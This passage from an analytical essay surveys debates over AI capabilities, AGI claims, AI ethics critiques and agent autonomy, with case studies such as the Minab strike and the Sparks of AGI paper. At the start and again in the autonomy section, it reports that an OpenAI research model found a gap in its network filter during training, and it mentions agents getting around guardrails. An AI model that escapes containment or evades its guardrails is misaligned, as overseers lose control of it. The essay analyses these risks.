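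Treating the AI as a tool correctly places responsibility on OpenAI, which built the environment, left the gap in it and decided to train a powerful model there. Saying that the model "escaped" draws attention to the model and makes it easy to forget OpenAI's part. TechSpot also reported in its headline that the kill switch failed, but bad engineering can cause that without any resistance from the model.

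However, the tool framing does not explain how OpenAI should guard against the next incident. Engineers usually protect a system against faults they can foresee, but a model that tries many approaches may find a fault they missed. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs with no live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. These precautions make sense if the model being trained may search for weaknesses, as the agent framing predicts.

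Internet access is useful for almost any task, so the incident fits the argument about instrumental goals. But it is weak evidence that the model was seeking freedom or power. The model may have been looking for a shortcut to an answer, which requires no plan beyond the task. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need to know what the model was working on, what it did with the access and whether it tried to hide its actions.

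### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children. The US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps select targets. Press reports citing US officials confirmed US involvement and blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

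Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) puts the number of children killed at 123. It reported in September that a Pentagon investigation had reached similar conclusions about the intelligence and the use of AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. In *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, Chennamkulath (2026) describes the basic problem as an old one: the site had changed, and nobody had adequately updated the military's record of it.

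In this case, the tool framing explains most of what is publicly known. There is no sign that Maven pursued a goal of its own, and saying "the AI chose a school" would obscure the role of the people who kept the records, ignored the warnings and set the pace of the attack. The US military has made similar mistakes without AI. In 1988, the warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew.

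Palantir's statement may be true and still leave much unexplained, as the autopilot's certification did on Flight 447. Software can work as specified and still be badly designed for its job, for example if it presents old records as if they were as reliable as new ones. It is not publicly known whether Maven did this. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. The person who approved the strike may become a moral crumple zone if the inquiry goes no further than them.

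Bryson's rule about operators helps little unless the operator had a real chance to catch the error. O'Connor reports that the US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One team checking them in turn would have had less than 90 seconds for each. Many teams presumably worked at once, and they may have reviewed some targets before the war, so the time per target could have been much longer. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, says operators have very little time to review the intelligence and confirm that a target is legitimate.

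Chan and colleagues' account covers a case that a simple choice between tool and agent would miss. In principle, a system's impact stays indirect if a human approves every strike. But as the time for each decision shrinks, approval becomes a formality and the system's recommendations affect the world more directly. A military can therefore give a system more agency in practice by giving its supervisors less time, without changing the software.

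Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine makes the decision. He told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that would help AI tools prevent civilian deaths, so they don't get them.

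## The claim that GPT-4 showed sparks of general intelligence

One paper in March 2023 brought together the disputes over understanding, benchmarks and agency. On March 22, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, fourteen Microsoft researchers posted *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023). They wrote that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early but incomplete version of AGI. Within weeks, an open letter had cited the paper in support of a pause in AI development, and Emily Bender and other AI ethics researchers were calling the paper hype.

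### What the Microsoft researchers tested

Bubeck and colleagues worked at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and tested an early, text-only version of GPT-4 before its public release, while OpenAI was still developing it. They did not know what was in the training data, so they assumed that it might include every existing benchmark. They therefore made up most of their tasks and asked follow-up questions, much as a psychologist might interview someone. They admitted that this method was subjective and might not meet the usual standards of scientific evaluation.

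The best-known task was to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing pictures with code that places shapes at coordinates. GPT-4's unicorns were crude but recognizable, and the radio programme This American Life later published one with its episode *Greetings, People Of Earth*. The drawings improved over about a month as OpenAI refined the model. The researchers also deleted the horn from the code and asked GPT-4 to restore it, which it did in the right place. To do that, a model has to work out from the code which shapes make up the head.

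Another task was to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable way. An earlier version of ChatGPT suggested balancing the eggs on top of the nail. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three, to spread the weight, and resting the laptop on them.

In one quantitative test, the researchers gave GPT-4 a set of 100 programming problems that the practice site LeetCode had published after the model's main training data ended. It solved 38 percent at the first attempt, about the same as the site's human users, and 53 percent within five attempts. One of OpenAI's earlier models solved 19 percent at the first attempt.

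The paper also reports many failures. When GPT-4 had to answer immediately, it got only 58 percent of sums such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 right. When it wrote out the steps, it made no mistakes on such sums with numbers up to 40. Asked for a short poem whose last line reversed the words of the first, it wrote a sensible first line and a gibberish last line. Bubeck and colleagues suspected that the model could not plan ahead because it produces one token at a time and cannot go back. They also noted that it stated falsehoods confidently, was sensitive to the wording of a question and did not learn from experience.

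The first version of the paper took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement signed by 52 researchers. The statement describes a very general mental capability that includes the ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, understand complex ideas, and learn quickly and from experience. According to the paper, GPT-4 was poor at planning and entirely lacked the ability to learn quickly and from experience. "Sparks" was therefore a fairly cautious word for the results, though the title was unlikely to sound cautious because it also contained "artificial general intelligence".

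### Secrecy, contamination and selective examples

Other scientists could not repeat the experiments because they did not have the early version of GPT-4. OpenAI had also released the model without describing its size, training data or training method, as VentureBeat's *With GPT-4, dangers of Stochastic Parrots remain, say researchers* reported that month. Marcus titled his reply to the paper "The Sparks of AGI? Or the End of Science?". In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and Emily Bender called the paper "junk science" and said that nobody could test the claim that OpenAI's systems solve problems that were not in their training data.

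Anyone who paid for ChatGPT could give the released GPT-4 the same tasks, but it was not the model described in the paper. Bubeck said in a talk at the time that the unicorn drawings got worse as OpenAI trained GPT-4 to be safer, so an outsider who got a bad unicorn could not tell whether the paper was wrong or the model had changed. But Hanna and Bender go too far when they say that nobody could test the claim about new problems, because a tester who invents a problem after a model's release can be fairly sure it was not in the training data.

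Contamination was a real concern with GPT-4. That same month, the programmer Horace He reported that it solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on the competition site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones, which looks very much like memorization. The LeetCode result is evidence against memorization, since those problems were also recent, though they tend to follow more familiar patterns. Copying could explain how GPT-4 drew a unicorn in TikZ, since someone may well have published one before 2023, but it less easily explains how GPT-4 put the horn back on one of its own drawings.

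The complaint about selective examples is harder to answer. Readers of the paper see mostly single conversations and do not know how many others the researchers had. A model that succeeds at a task one time in three has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and a paper could print only that success. One good answer shows that a model can do something, and the paper is convincing evidence that GPT-4 could do many things its predecessors could not. It is much weaker evidence for the abstract's claim that GPT-4's performance was "strikingly close to human-level" on all of the tasks, because that depends on how often GPT-4 succeeds.

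### Arkoudas and Häggström on whether GPT-4 could reason

Arkoudas (2023), in *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, used much the same method as Bubeck and colleagues and reached the opposite conclusion. He wrote 21 simple reasoning problems, most from scratch and the rest by altering known puzzles, and examined GPT-4's answers by hand. GPT-4 solved none of them. One problem gave a woman's heart rate at 9 a.m. and her blood pressure at 7 p.m., said that she died at 11 p.m., and asked whether she was alive at noon. GPT-4 answered that there was not enough information.

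Konstantine Arkoudas is an unusual sceptic because he thinks that language models build genuine abstractions and are not "mere stochastic parrots". He also accepts that only testing can show whether a particular model can reason. He defines reasoning as drawing conclusions and justifying them, so GPT-4's explanations troubled him more than its wrong answers. Bad reasoning is much harder to hide in a proof than in a multiple-choice test, where a model can still pick the right option.

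Arkoudas also anticipated the reply that people make mistakes too. A trained singer sometimes hits a false note, and a tired logician slips up but corrects the error when someone points it out. He thought GPT-4's errors were different, because a person who made them consistently would lack basic concepts, such as what it means for one statement to follow from another. He added that he would not organise international conferences on whether such a person's reasoning might threaten humanity with extinction. In his case, at least, the belief that AI poses little danger follows directly from a low estimate of what it can do.

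Häggström responded in 2024 that Arkoudas writes "as if humans never made such mistakes", and referred readers to his fuller answer, *Are large language models intelligent?* (2023), which first appeared on his blog in April 2023, four months before Arkoudas's paper. In it, he goes through the usual arguments that language models have no intelligence and checks whether each would also show that humans have none. He argues that saying stupid things cannot prove a complete lack of intelligence, because people say them too. If the claim is only that GPT-4 says them more often than people do, the difference is one of degree and depends on which tasks the tester chooses.

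This is a good reply to anyone who says that GPT-4 has no intelligence at all, but Arkoudas had made a narrower claim and already dealt with the appeal to human error. A better objection is that he judges a machine as he would judge a person. If someone could not work out that a woman who died at 11 p.m. was alive at noon, we would suspect that their brilliant answers elsewhere were memorized, because human abilities tend to go together. Psychologists call the statistical factor behind this tendency *g*, and disagree about whether it reflects a single underlying ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that responses to the Microsoft paper divided along similar lines.

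A language model's abilities may not be correlated the way a person's are. If they are not, a model's failures on easy problems do not show that its successes on hard ones were fake. But a dozen impressive successes would then also be weak evidence of how well the model would do on other tasks, which would undermine the Microsoft paper's argument.

### Where the definition came from

The psychologist Linda Gottfredson wrote the 1994 statement for *The Wall Street Journal* during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book that discussed racial differences in IQ. Besides defining intelligence, she gave average IQs of about 100 for white Americans and 85 for Black Americans, and wrote that genetics might be part of the reason. Bubeck and colleagues cited a 1997 reprint. Bender and Hanna linked to it in the notes for *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023), an episode of their podcast, Mystery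 AI Hype Theater 3000. An Icelandic web developer's note, *Linda Gottfredson* (2023), simply linked to a profile of her by the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors extremists in the United States.

As a defender of the paper could point out, the quoted definition does not mention race, and GPT-4 would have drawn the same unicorns under any other definition. The definition's origin is no evidence about what GPT-4 can do, but its use suggests that the researchers had not looked closely at the history of the concept in their title. The definition is also too vague to support a strong conclusion, because it lists abilities without specifying how much of each a system needs.

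Bender was still making a related argument in 2026, writing that people keep applying the term "artificial intelligence" to different things. She says that systems for folding proteins, playing chess and translating are separate and purpose-built, so seeing one flexible learner behind them all is an illusion. This fairly describes a chess engine and a protein model. But a single model did everything in the Microsoft paper, from the unicorn to the programming problems, and its range is what most needs explaining.

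### The pause letter and its two citations

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated March 22, the same day as the Microsoft paper. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter.

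The letter begins by saying that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". As evidence, a note lists twelve works, the first of which is the stochastic parrots paper, a famous work of AI ethics. The next paragraph says that AI systems "are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks". The evidence cited for this is the Microsoft paper and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, both from companies with a financial interest in the model.

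The letter's first citation is misleading. In 2021, Bender and colleagues warned of serious risks from systems that, in their view, understand nothing but that people wrongly credit with understanding. Their argument does not depend on human-competitive intelligence. The letter lists their paper beside books about superintelligence as though they all described the same danger.

Timnit Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied to the letter on March 31. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them agreeing with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to identify synthetic media, which they had proposed in 2021. But they said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations and directed attention to the risks of imagined "powerful digital minds". In a longer extract in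 *I also urge you to read this just-published message* (2023), they said they were not surprised to see such a letter from a longtermist organisation, but were dismayed by how many computing professionals had supported it.

The four researchers were also asking for regulation, so they were not defending the laboratories. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, argues that the harms are already happening, that they result from what people and corporations do with automated systems, and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. Mitchell's objection in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* was more practical. She said it was unclear what would count as "more powerful than GPT4". The letter did not propose a way to measure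 this, so a laboratory could not have known whether it was complying.

The Microsoft paper made some people more worried about what AI could do and others more worried about what companies were saying about it. An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose that before reading the paper, two people are each 20 percent confident that GPT-4 has broad, general ability, and both think Microsoft would be 90 percent likely to publish such a paper if it did. The first reader thinks Microsoft would be only 30 percent likely to publish it if GPT-4 lacked that ability, so the paper should raise her confidence to about 43 percent. The second reader puts that chance at 80 percent, because impressive examples are easy to find and Microsoft has money at stake. His confidence should rise only to about 22 percent, and he now has a prominent example of the marketing he was already worried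 about.

These two readers already disagree about whether to trust Microsoft, and that helps to produce their disagreement about AI. This is a problem for the idea that beliefs about capability are the root of the split. The second reader's distrust was reasonable in 2023, when most of the evidence came from OpenAI and its largest investor, but it justifies less doubt once outsiders can run their own tests. In May 2026, Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quoted Bender calling the companies' warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". That same month, an AI system solved nearly half of FrontierMath's hardest problems in Epoch AI's test.

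Some people, such as Gary Marcus, do not fit either reaction. Marcus thought that the paper's claims could not be tested, but he still signed the letter calling for a pause because he worried that companies were releasing powerful but unreliable systems with very little oversight.

### Later claims that AGI has arrived

In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, went further than Microsoft's researchers in the essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They argued that AGI is defined by its generality and that the leading models already had it, since one model could handle many subjects, tasks and languages and follow instructions for jobs its developers had not planned. They compared these models to ENIAC, a 1945 machine that was slow and unreliable but still the first general-purpose electronic computer.

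The comparison is helpful because it separates how general a system is from how well it works. But intelligence has no exact definition, whereas a general-purpose computer has a mathematical one, which ENIAC met no matter how often its valves failed. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* observed in 2024 that the lack of a definition makes announcements about AGI hard to interpret.

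The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, made a more careful case in *Nature* in February 2026. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "we are no longer alone in the space of general intelligence". They define general intelligence by breadth (ability in many areas) and depth (strong performance within those areas). They argue that it doesn't require perfection, since no human can do everything.

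Chen and colleagues assessed the evidence in three tiers, according to Erika Johnson, writing for the university. The first is basic literacy and conversation good enough to pass a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging messages. In one 2025 test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. The second tier includes gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make. Chen and colleagues placed the best models in the second tier and argued that this is enough for general intelligence, because we do not deny it to people who never reach the third.

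They also answer several familiar objections. They respond to the objection that models make things up by noting that people have false memories. They argue that models' lack of bodies doesn't rule out intelligence either, since the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. They consider speed and profitability possible results of general intelligence, not part of what it is.

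Some of the objections from 2023 are much weaker against claims like these. Contamination cannot explain how AI solved open mathematics problems in 2026. Secrecy also matters less for such results, because anyone can check a Lean proof without access to the system that wrote it. The complaint about selective examples is still a good one, because outsiders depend on the company to learn how many attempts a result took. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) adds that test scores still vary with the wording of the question and the tools available, and recommends treating claims about these models as rough estimates.

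Arkoudas seems to have been roughly right about GPT-4 but wrong to think it implausible that its successors would reason like a competent engineer. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues scored models on ten broad abilities drawn from psychologists' theories of human intelligence, each worth up to 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100, with 0 for reasoning about new problems, while GPT-5 scored 57, with 7 for reasoning.

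Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, a weakness that Bubeck and colleagues had noticed in 2023. This is also awkward for Chen and colleagues, who, according to Johnson, complain that companies set the bar for AGI too high by demanding, among other things, instant learning. But remembering next week what a colleague explained today is an ordinary human ability, and the definition in the Microsoft paper included learning from experience. Agents can save notes in a file and read them later, which helps, but an employee who relied entirely on notes would be at a serious disadvantage.

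The problem of definition also remains. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from discussing general intelligence to discussing AGI. For many readers, "AGI" means a machine that can do most paid work or escape human control, and a machine could match an ordinary person's range of abilities without being able to do either. Chen and colleagues themselves treat autonomy as separate from intelligence, though they consider it an urgent reason for better governance. A safety researcher could therefore accept all their claims about current models without raising her estimate of the chance of an AI takeover.

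## How AI ethics scholars answered agents and frontier models after 2023

AI ethics scholars have responded in different ways to the models that followed GPT-4. Some argue that how well AI works is the wrong question. Others accept that agents have new abilities and study how those abilities can hurt people, but reject AGI as a goal. Still others expect AI to keep improving quickly but to change society slowly.

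### Who pays when AI works

In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender and Alex Hanna treat "AI" as a marketing term for a mix of automation tools. They want people to ask what each product automates, how it was tested, and who gains or loses from it. Like Raji and colleagues, they think that both warnings of extinction and promises of a paradise built by superintelligence advertise the technology.

This approach still touches on what AI can do. Techtonic's *Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna, authors, "The AI Con"* (2025), the web page for a radio interview about the book, cites a study of 25,000 workers in which people who used AI saved only about 3 percent of their time. That figure is now weak evidence because agents have become far more capable since the June 2025 interview. The study also found that only 3 to 7 percent of the productivity gains reached workers as higher pay. This finding supports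 Bender and Hanna better, because who gets the gains matters more as the gains grow.

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, made a more political version of the case in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. It described AGI as the argument to end all arguments. If a machine is about to cure diseases and solve climate change, objections to its electricity use or to its maker's market power seem petty.

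In *Deconstructing AI Hype* (2026), Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that hype is a problem because it helps the industry concentrate power, spread AI quickly and deprive the public of a say, not because it misdescribes AI. Many critics respond by teaching people what AI can and cannot do. Green prefers to undermine the legitimacy of the people who spread hype and to organize movements that demand alternatives.

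One strength of this argument is that no benchmark score can refute it, because a company can hold too much power whether its product is brilliant or useless. But setting capabilities aside is also a weakness, because people who want democratic control over a technology need to know roughly what it does. They would regulate a fraudulent product very differently from one that can hack into a power station.

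In *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, Ray and Guest (2026) also criticize their own side. They disagree both with critics who use the stochastic parrot metaphor to dismiss language models and with those who treat each improvement as a reason to soften their criticism. They think the issue is "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost", and are especially concerned about intellectual and caring work that women have traditionally done.

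Suppose a clinic replaces its receptionists with an agent that books appointments faultlessly. A test of the agent would record a success, but not that the receptionists lost their jobs or that nurses now have to calm frightened patients whom the receptionists used to reassure. Developers' evaluations of AI leave out such effects, and making the agent more accurate would not change that.

However, Ray and Guest also say that delegating work to a language model replaces thinking with statistical pattern-matching. This claim about what happens inside the model can be tested against the same evidence as Bender's claims about understanding. Their argument about who is harmed would be stronger without it, since the receptionists lose their jobs whether or not the claim is true.

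### Disagreement about refusing AI

In *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) call it an "untenable middle ground" to recognize the harms of these systems while still allowing for responsible use. When people say that AI could make health advice or education more accessible, they answer that a real need doesn't make the product beneficial, effective or worth its costs. This is true, but showing that a given product fails on any of those counts would require testing it, which brings back the question of how well it works.

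Other critics think opposing AI as a whole is a mistake. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that protesting against "AI" in general reinforces the companies' hype, because the word does not refer to any one thing. Bender agrees that it does not, but she draws a different conclusion.

*A few notes on the state of AI right now* (Karpf, 2026) uses an example to show why vagueness about what counts as AI helps the industry. The journalist A.J. Jacobs tried to live without AI for 48 hours and concluded that it was almost impossible, partly because Gmail uses machine learning to filter spam. By that definition, everybody already depends on AI, and a useful spam filter seems to support promises about superintelligence. Karpf thinks AI products are real but the future the companies promise is "vaporware", an industry term for products that never arrive.

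Kagan-Kans (2026) argues in *The left is missing out on AI* that this kind of criticism has been politically harmful. He says the left has persuaded itself to hate, mock and ignore AI all at once, and so has ceded to the right the debate about a technology that could affect billions of livelihoods. His charge is unfair to Green, who wants people to organize because AI is spreading. It is more accurate about critics who expected AI to fail and so made no plans for its success.

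### Replies to the hacking and mathematics results

During the summer of 2026, AI companies publicized a series of results in hacking and mathematics. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender replied in September with *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* (2026), in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review. They say that experts who examined the hacking incidents found mostly poor security, and that the mathematics was less novel than it looked. They also object to the phrase "rogue model". A Turkish version, Bianet's *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026), adds that such language helps companies market their products as superhuman and avoid answering for their own actions.

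The point about responsibility holds however capable the models are. The point about security is weaker than it seems. Breaking into a poorly defended network doesn't show much skill, but many real networks are poorly defended, and a machine that can try them all is still dangerous.

October's proof of the local smoothing conjecture soon made the point about mathematics out of date. Gebru's general view does not seem to have changed. In an interview that November, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she and Duran discussed whether talk of superintelligence is a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power. Gebru said that AI data centres are not really necessary.

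Some of the sharpest criticism of OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts came from outside AI ethics. The computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton call the manuscripts "industrial pollution". In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that a proof becomes accepted knowledge only after people have read it, criticized it, generalized it and absorbed it into their own work. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply this to AI in *The Industrialization of Noise*, arguing that because human attention is limited, a flood of dense proofs makes it harder for mathematicians to find the ones worth understanding.

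The Association for Human Mathematics also condemned the release, saying that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was unimpressed by this objection. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) imagines the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan, a largely self-taught genius, who had asked him to prove his bizarre identities. Aaronson expects that mathematicians would find many uses for the ideas in the new papers if they understood them. He still wants mathematicians to hold AI companies to account for how they treat the field and for the danger of a catastrophe.

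DeMillo and Lipton's objection has much the same form as Ray and Guest's. A computer can check a proof, which saves some of the attention they worry about, but someone still has to work out why the result is true and what else it could be used for. A critic can therefore accept every proof and still say that the company has left the most laborious part of the work to other people.

### Five levels of autonomy

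Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the stochastic parrots paper, took agents seriously as a new source of danger. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), all at the AI company Hugging Face, rank systems by how much control people hand over to them. The examples in the last column of the table are invented.

| Level | What the model decides | Example in an office email program |
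|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Summarizes a message on the screen |
| Router | Which of the developer's paths to follow | Sends a message to sales or to complaints |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and with what inputs | Chooses the calendar tool and fills in a date |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take and when to stop | Exchanges messages until it has arranged a meeting |
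| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writes a program to move all the contacts to another service |

To see what changes along the scale, the researchers collected descriptions of agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and the news. They drew out 14 values, such as privacy, efficiency and truthfulness, and considered how more autonomy would affect each. They concluded that more autonomy increases the risks to privacy, safety and security. It could help or hurt efficiency, since an agent saves time if it is accurate but leaves its user with a series of mistakes to fix if it isn't.

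Errors accumulate quickly over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time and never corrects itself completes 20 steps without a mistake about 67 percent of the time, and 50 steps about 36 percent of the time. Good agents do better than this because they catch and fix some of their errors, but a small error rate still matters more as people check less often.

Mitchell and colleagues also borrow from AI safety when they worry that individually safe actions could combine into something harmful, which they compare to instrumental convergence and the paperclip maximizer. They add that an agent might find a way around its guardrails. Yet they doubt that AI agents have the beliefs and desires that philosophers usually require for real agency. They think a system can be dangerous because of what it can do, regardless of what it understands.

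Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when US military computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared warning systems and discovered the mistake. The case is good evidence for keeping people in control of nuclear weapons, but weaker evidence for a general ban on autonomous agents, because very few agents could start a war.

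The scale has a more basic problem. In the table, an agent counts as fully autonomous if it writes and runs new code, which ordinary programming agents routinely do. Elsewhere the researchers define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude an agent that stays inside an isolated test environment. The second definition is better, because a programming agent locked in such an environment is much less dangerous than a multi-step agent that can't write code but controls a company's bank account. Constraints can also fail, as they did when OpenAI's research model found a gap in its network filter in September 2026.

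Mitchell and colleagues say they find no clear benefit in full autonomy. This is hard to reconcile with their own analysis, in which agents become more helpful with each level of autonomy. They also recommend building reliable ways to override agents and verifying that agents stay within their limits. Many safety researchers would support this recommendation, which doesn't depend on the claim about benefits.

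### Assistants and the access they need

Google DeepMind's Iason Gabriel and dozens of co-authors had examined similar systems a year earlier in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which covers assistants that plan and carry out a series of actions for a user. They argued that an assistant should not put its user's interests above everything else, because the interests of its developer and the rest of society also count. They counted an assistant as misaligned if it steers its user towards the developer's products or harasses a restaurant into giving the user somebody else's table.

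This extends the safety researchers' word "alignment" to conflicts of interest, a traditional subject of ethics. It also raises problems that testing a single assistant would not reveal. If most people have an assistant that can book a doctor's appointment within a second of its becoming available, people without an assistant may never get an appointment, and this problem gets worse as the assistants improve.

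Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a co-founder of AI Now, has concentrated on privacy. In a talk in March 2025, she described an agent that finds a concert, buys the tickets and tells the user's friends. It would need access to the user's browser, credit card, calendar and messages. She expects any model powerful enough for the job to run on a company's servers, so the data would leave the phone. Signal's encryption protects messages in transit between phones, but not from an agent that the recipient has allowed to read them.

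Her objection also grows stronger as agents improve, because few people would give their bank details to an agent that usually bought the wrong tickets. The objection depends partly on engineering, since a company could run smaller models on the phone or limit what an agent may read, but the most capable agents will probably still need the most access.

Some harms come from how companies present AI rather than from its abilities. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that chatbots give users an illusion of control, and that people who rely on them too much lose skills and human contact. It recommends more work on systems that people do not converse with. For example, a hospital could use a model to mark suspicious areas on a scan without presenting it as a chatbot.

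### AGI as a goal for research

Someone can expect powerful AI and still think that researchers should not aim for AGI. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and 14 co-authors, including Mitchell and Salvaggio, argue against that goal. They say the term "AGI" makes researchers seem to share an aim when they want different things.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, but according to reports in December 2024, the company had agreed with Microsoft that it would count as having achieved AGI once its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system could meet either definition without meeting the other, and neither depends on whether people would be better off.

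Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also describe "generality debt". Developers who promise a system for every purpose can postpone deciding what it is for, but someone has to decide later. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it. If the advertised conditions are "any environment", nobody can say when the testing is complete.

They recommend stating specific goals, spreading resources over many of them and giving more people a say in choosing them. They support this with the history of AI. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades while companies invested heavily in expert systems, which are programs built from hand-written rules. Neural networks later succeeded partly because suitable chips happened to be available. If luck and fashion influenced what researchers tried so much, it is risky to put nearly all resources into one approach now.

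*Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* also considers the reply that better definitions would solve these problems. Its authors concede that some definitions are much more careful than others. But they think people like the goal because it gives the whole field a single vision, which conflicts with pursuing many goals. They also expect hype to follow the words "intelligence" and "general" however carefully researchers define them.

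The argument is stronger against AGI as a social goal than against AGI as an engineering goal. By 2026, companies that set out to build general systems had produced models that could prove theorems and write software, so the aim was evidently not too vague to guide useful work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could correctly answer that nobody knows what the same money would have achieved if companies had spread it more widely, but this is not evidence that the alternatives would have done better.

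Some safety researchers could accept much of this, since someone who fears losing control of AGI has an even stronger reason not to make it the goal of a whole field. Ethics scholars would still stress that the goal is confused, while safety researchers would stress that companies might reach it.

### Fast progress and slow effects

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with AI safety on different grounds. They reject the idea of AI as a separate species that will save or destroy us. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. A "normal" technology in their sense can still be important, since both of these transformed society.

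They distinguish inventing a method from turning it into a product, getting people to adopt the product, and reorganizing work around it. The later stages usually take longest. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, which took decades.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that discovering a drug takes four years and testing it in patients takes eight. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the whole process falls from 12 years to 8.4, a reduction of only 30 percent. Making discovery a thousand times faster would save just a few more months.

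One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a program that the health software company Epic sold for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It performed well in the company's own tests, but when outside researchers tested it at a hospital, it missed about two-thirds of cases. It had learned to use, among other clues, whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor already suspected an infection. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that organizations will adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because they have to find such faults first.

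Hundreds of hospitals were already using the program when the outside researchers published their results. Even if a system's benefits have to wait for careful testing, its failures can harm people before then, as the cancelled visas in Britain and Idaho's cuts to disability support also showed.

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and insists that governance and work on alignment are urgent. The most serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor is that some dangers don't require wide adoption. One criminal can use a model to attack a hospital while the hospital is still deciding whether to buy it. A company may also lose control of a model that it has not released. They would answer that society can prepare by strengthening its defences, but defences also take time to adopt.

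That November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, when they announced a new research organization, STABL. They chart views of AI on two axes, one for how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and the other for how seriously they take the obstacles between a new ability and its effects.

Kapoor and colleagues think many AI company leaders see AI's power but overlook the obstacles it faces, and so expect superintelligence to overcome everything in its way. They say the same of some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing down AI's development. Others notice the obstacles but miss how powerful AI is. They tend to treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues take both the power and the obstacles seriously. If clinical trials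 hold up new drugs, for example, they want to know whether trials could be made faster without becoming less safe.

The chart usefully separates two beliefs that people often treat as one. Two people can agree that AI will soon outperform scientists and still disagree by decades about when patients will benefit. Better measurements of AI cannot settle that disagreement because it is about hospitals, regulators and companies.

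### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

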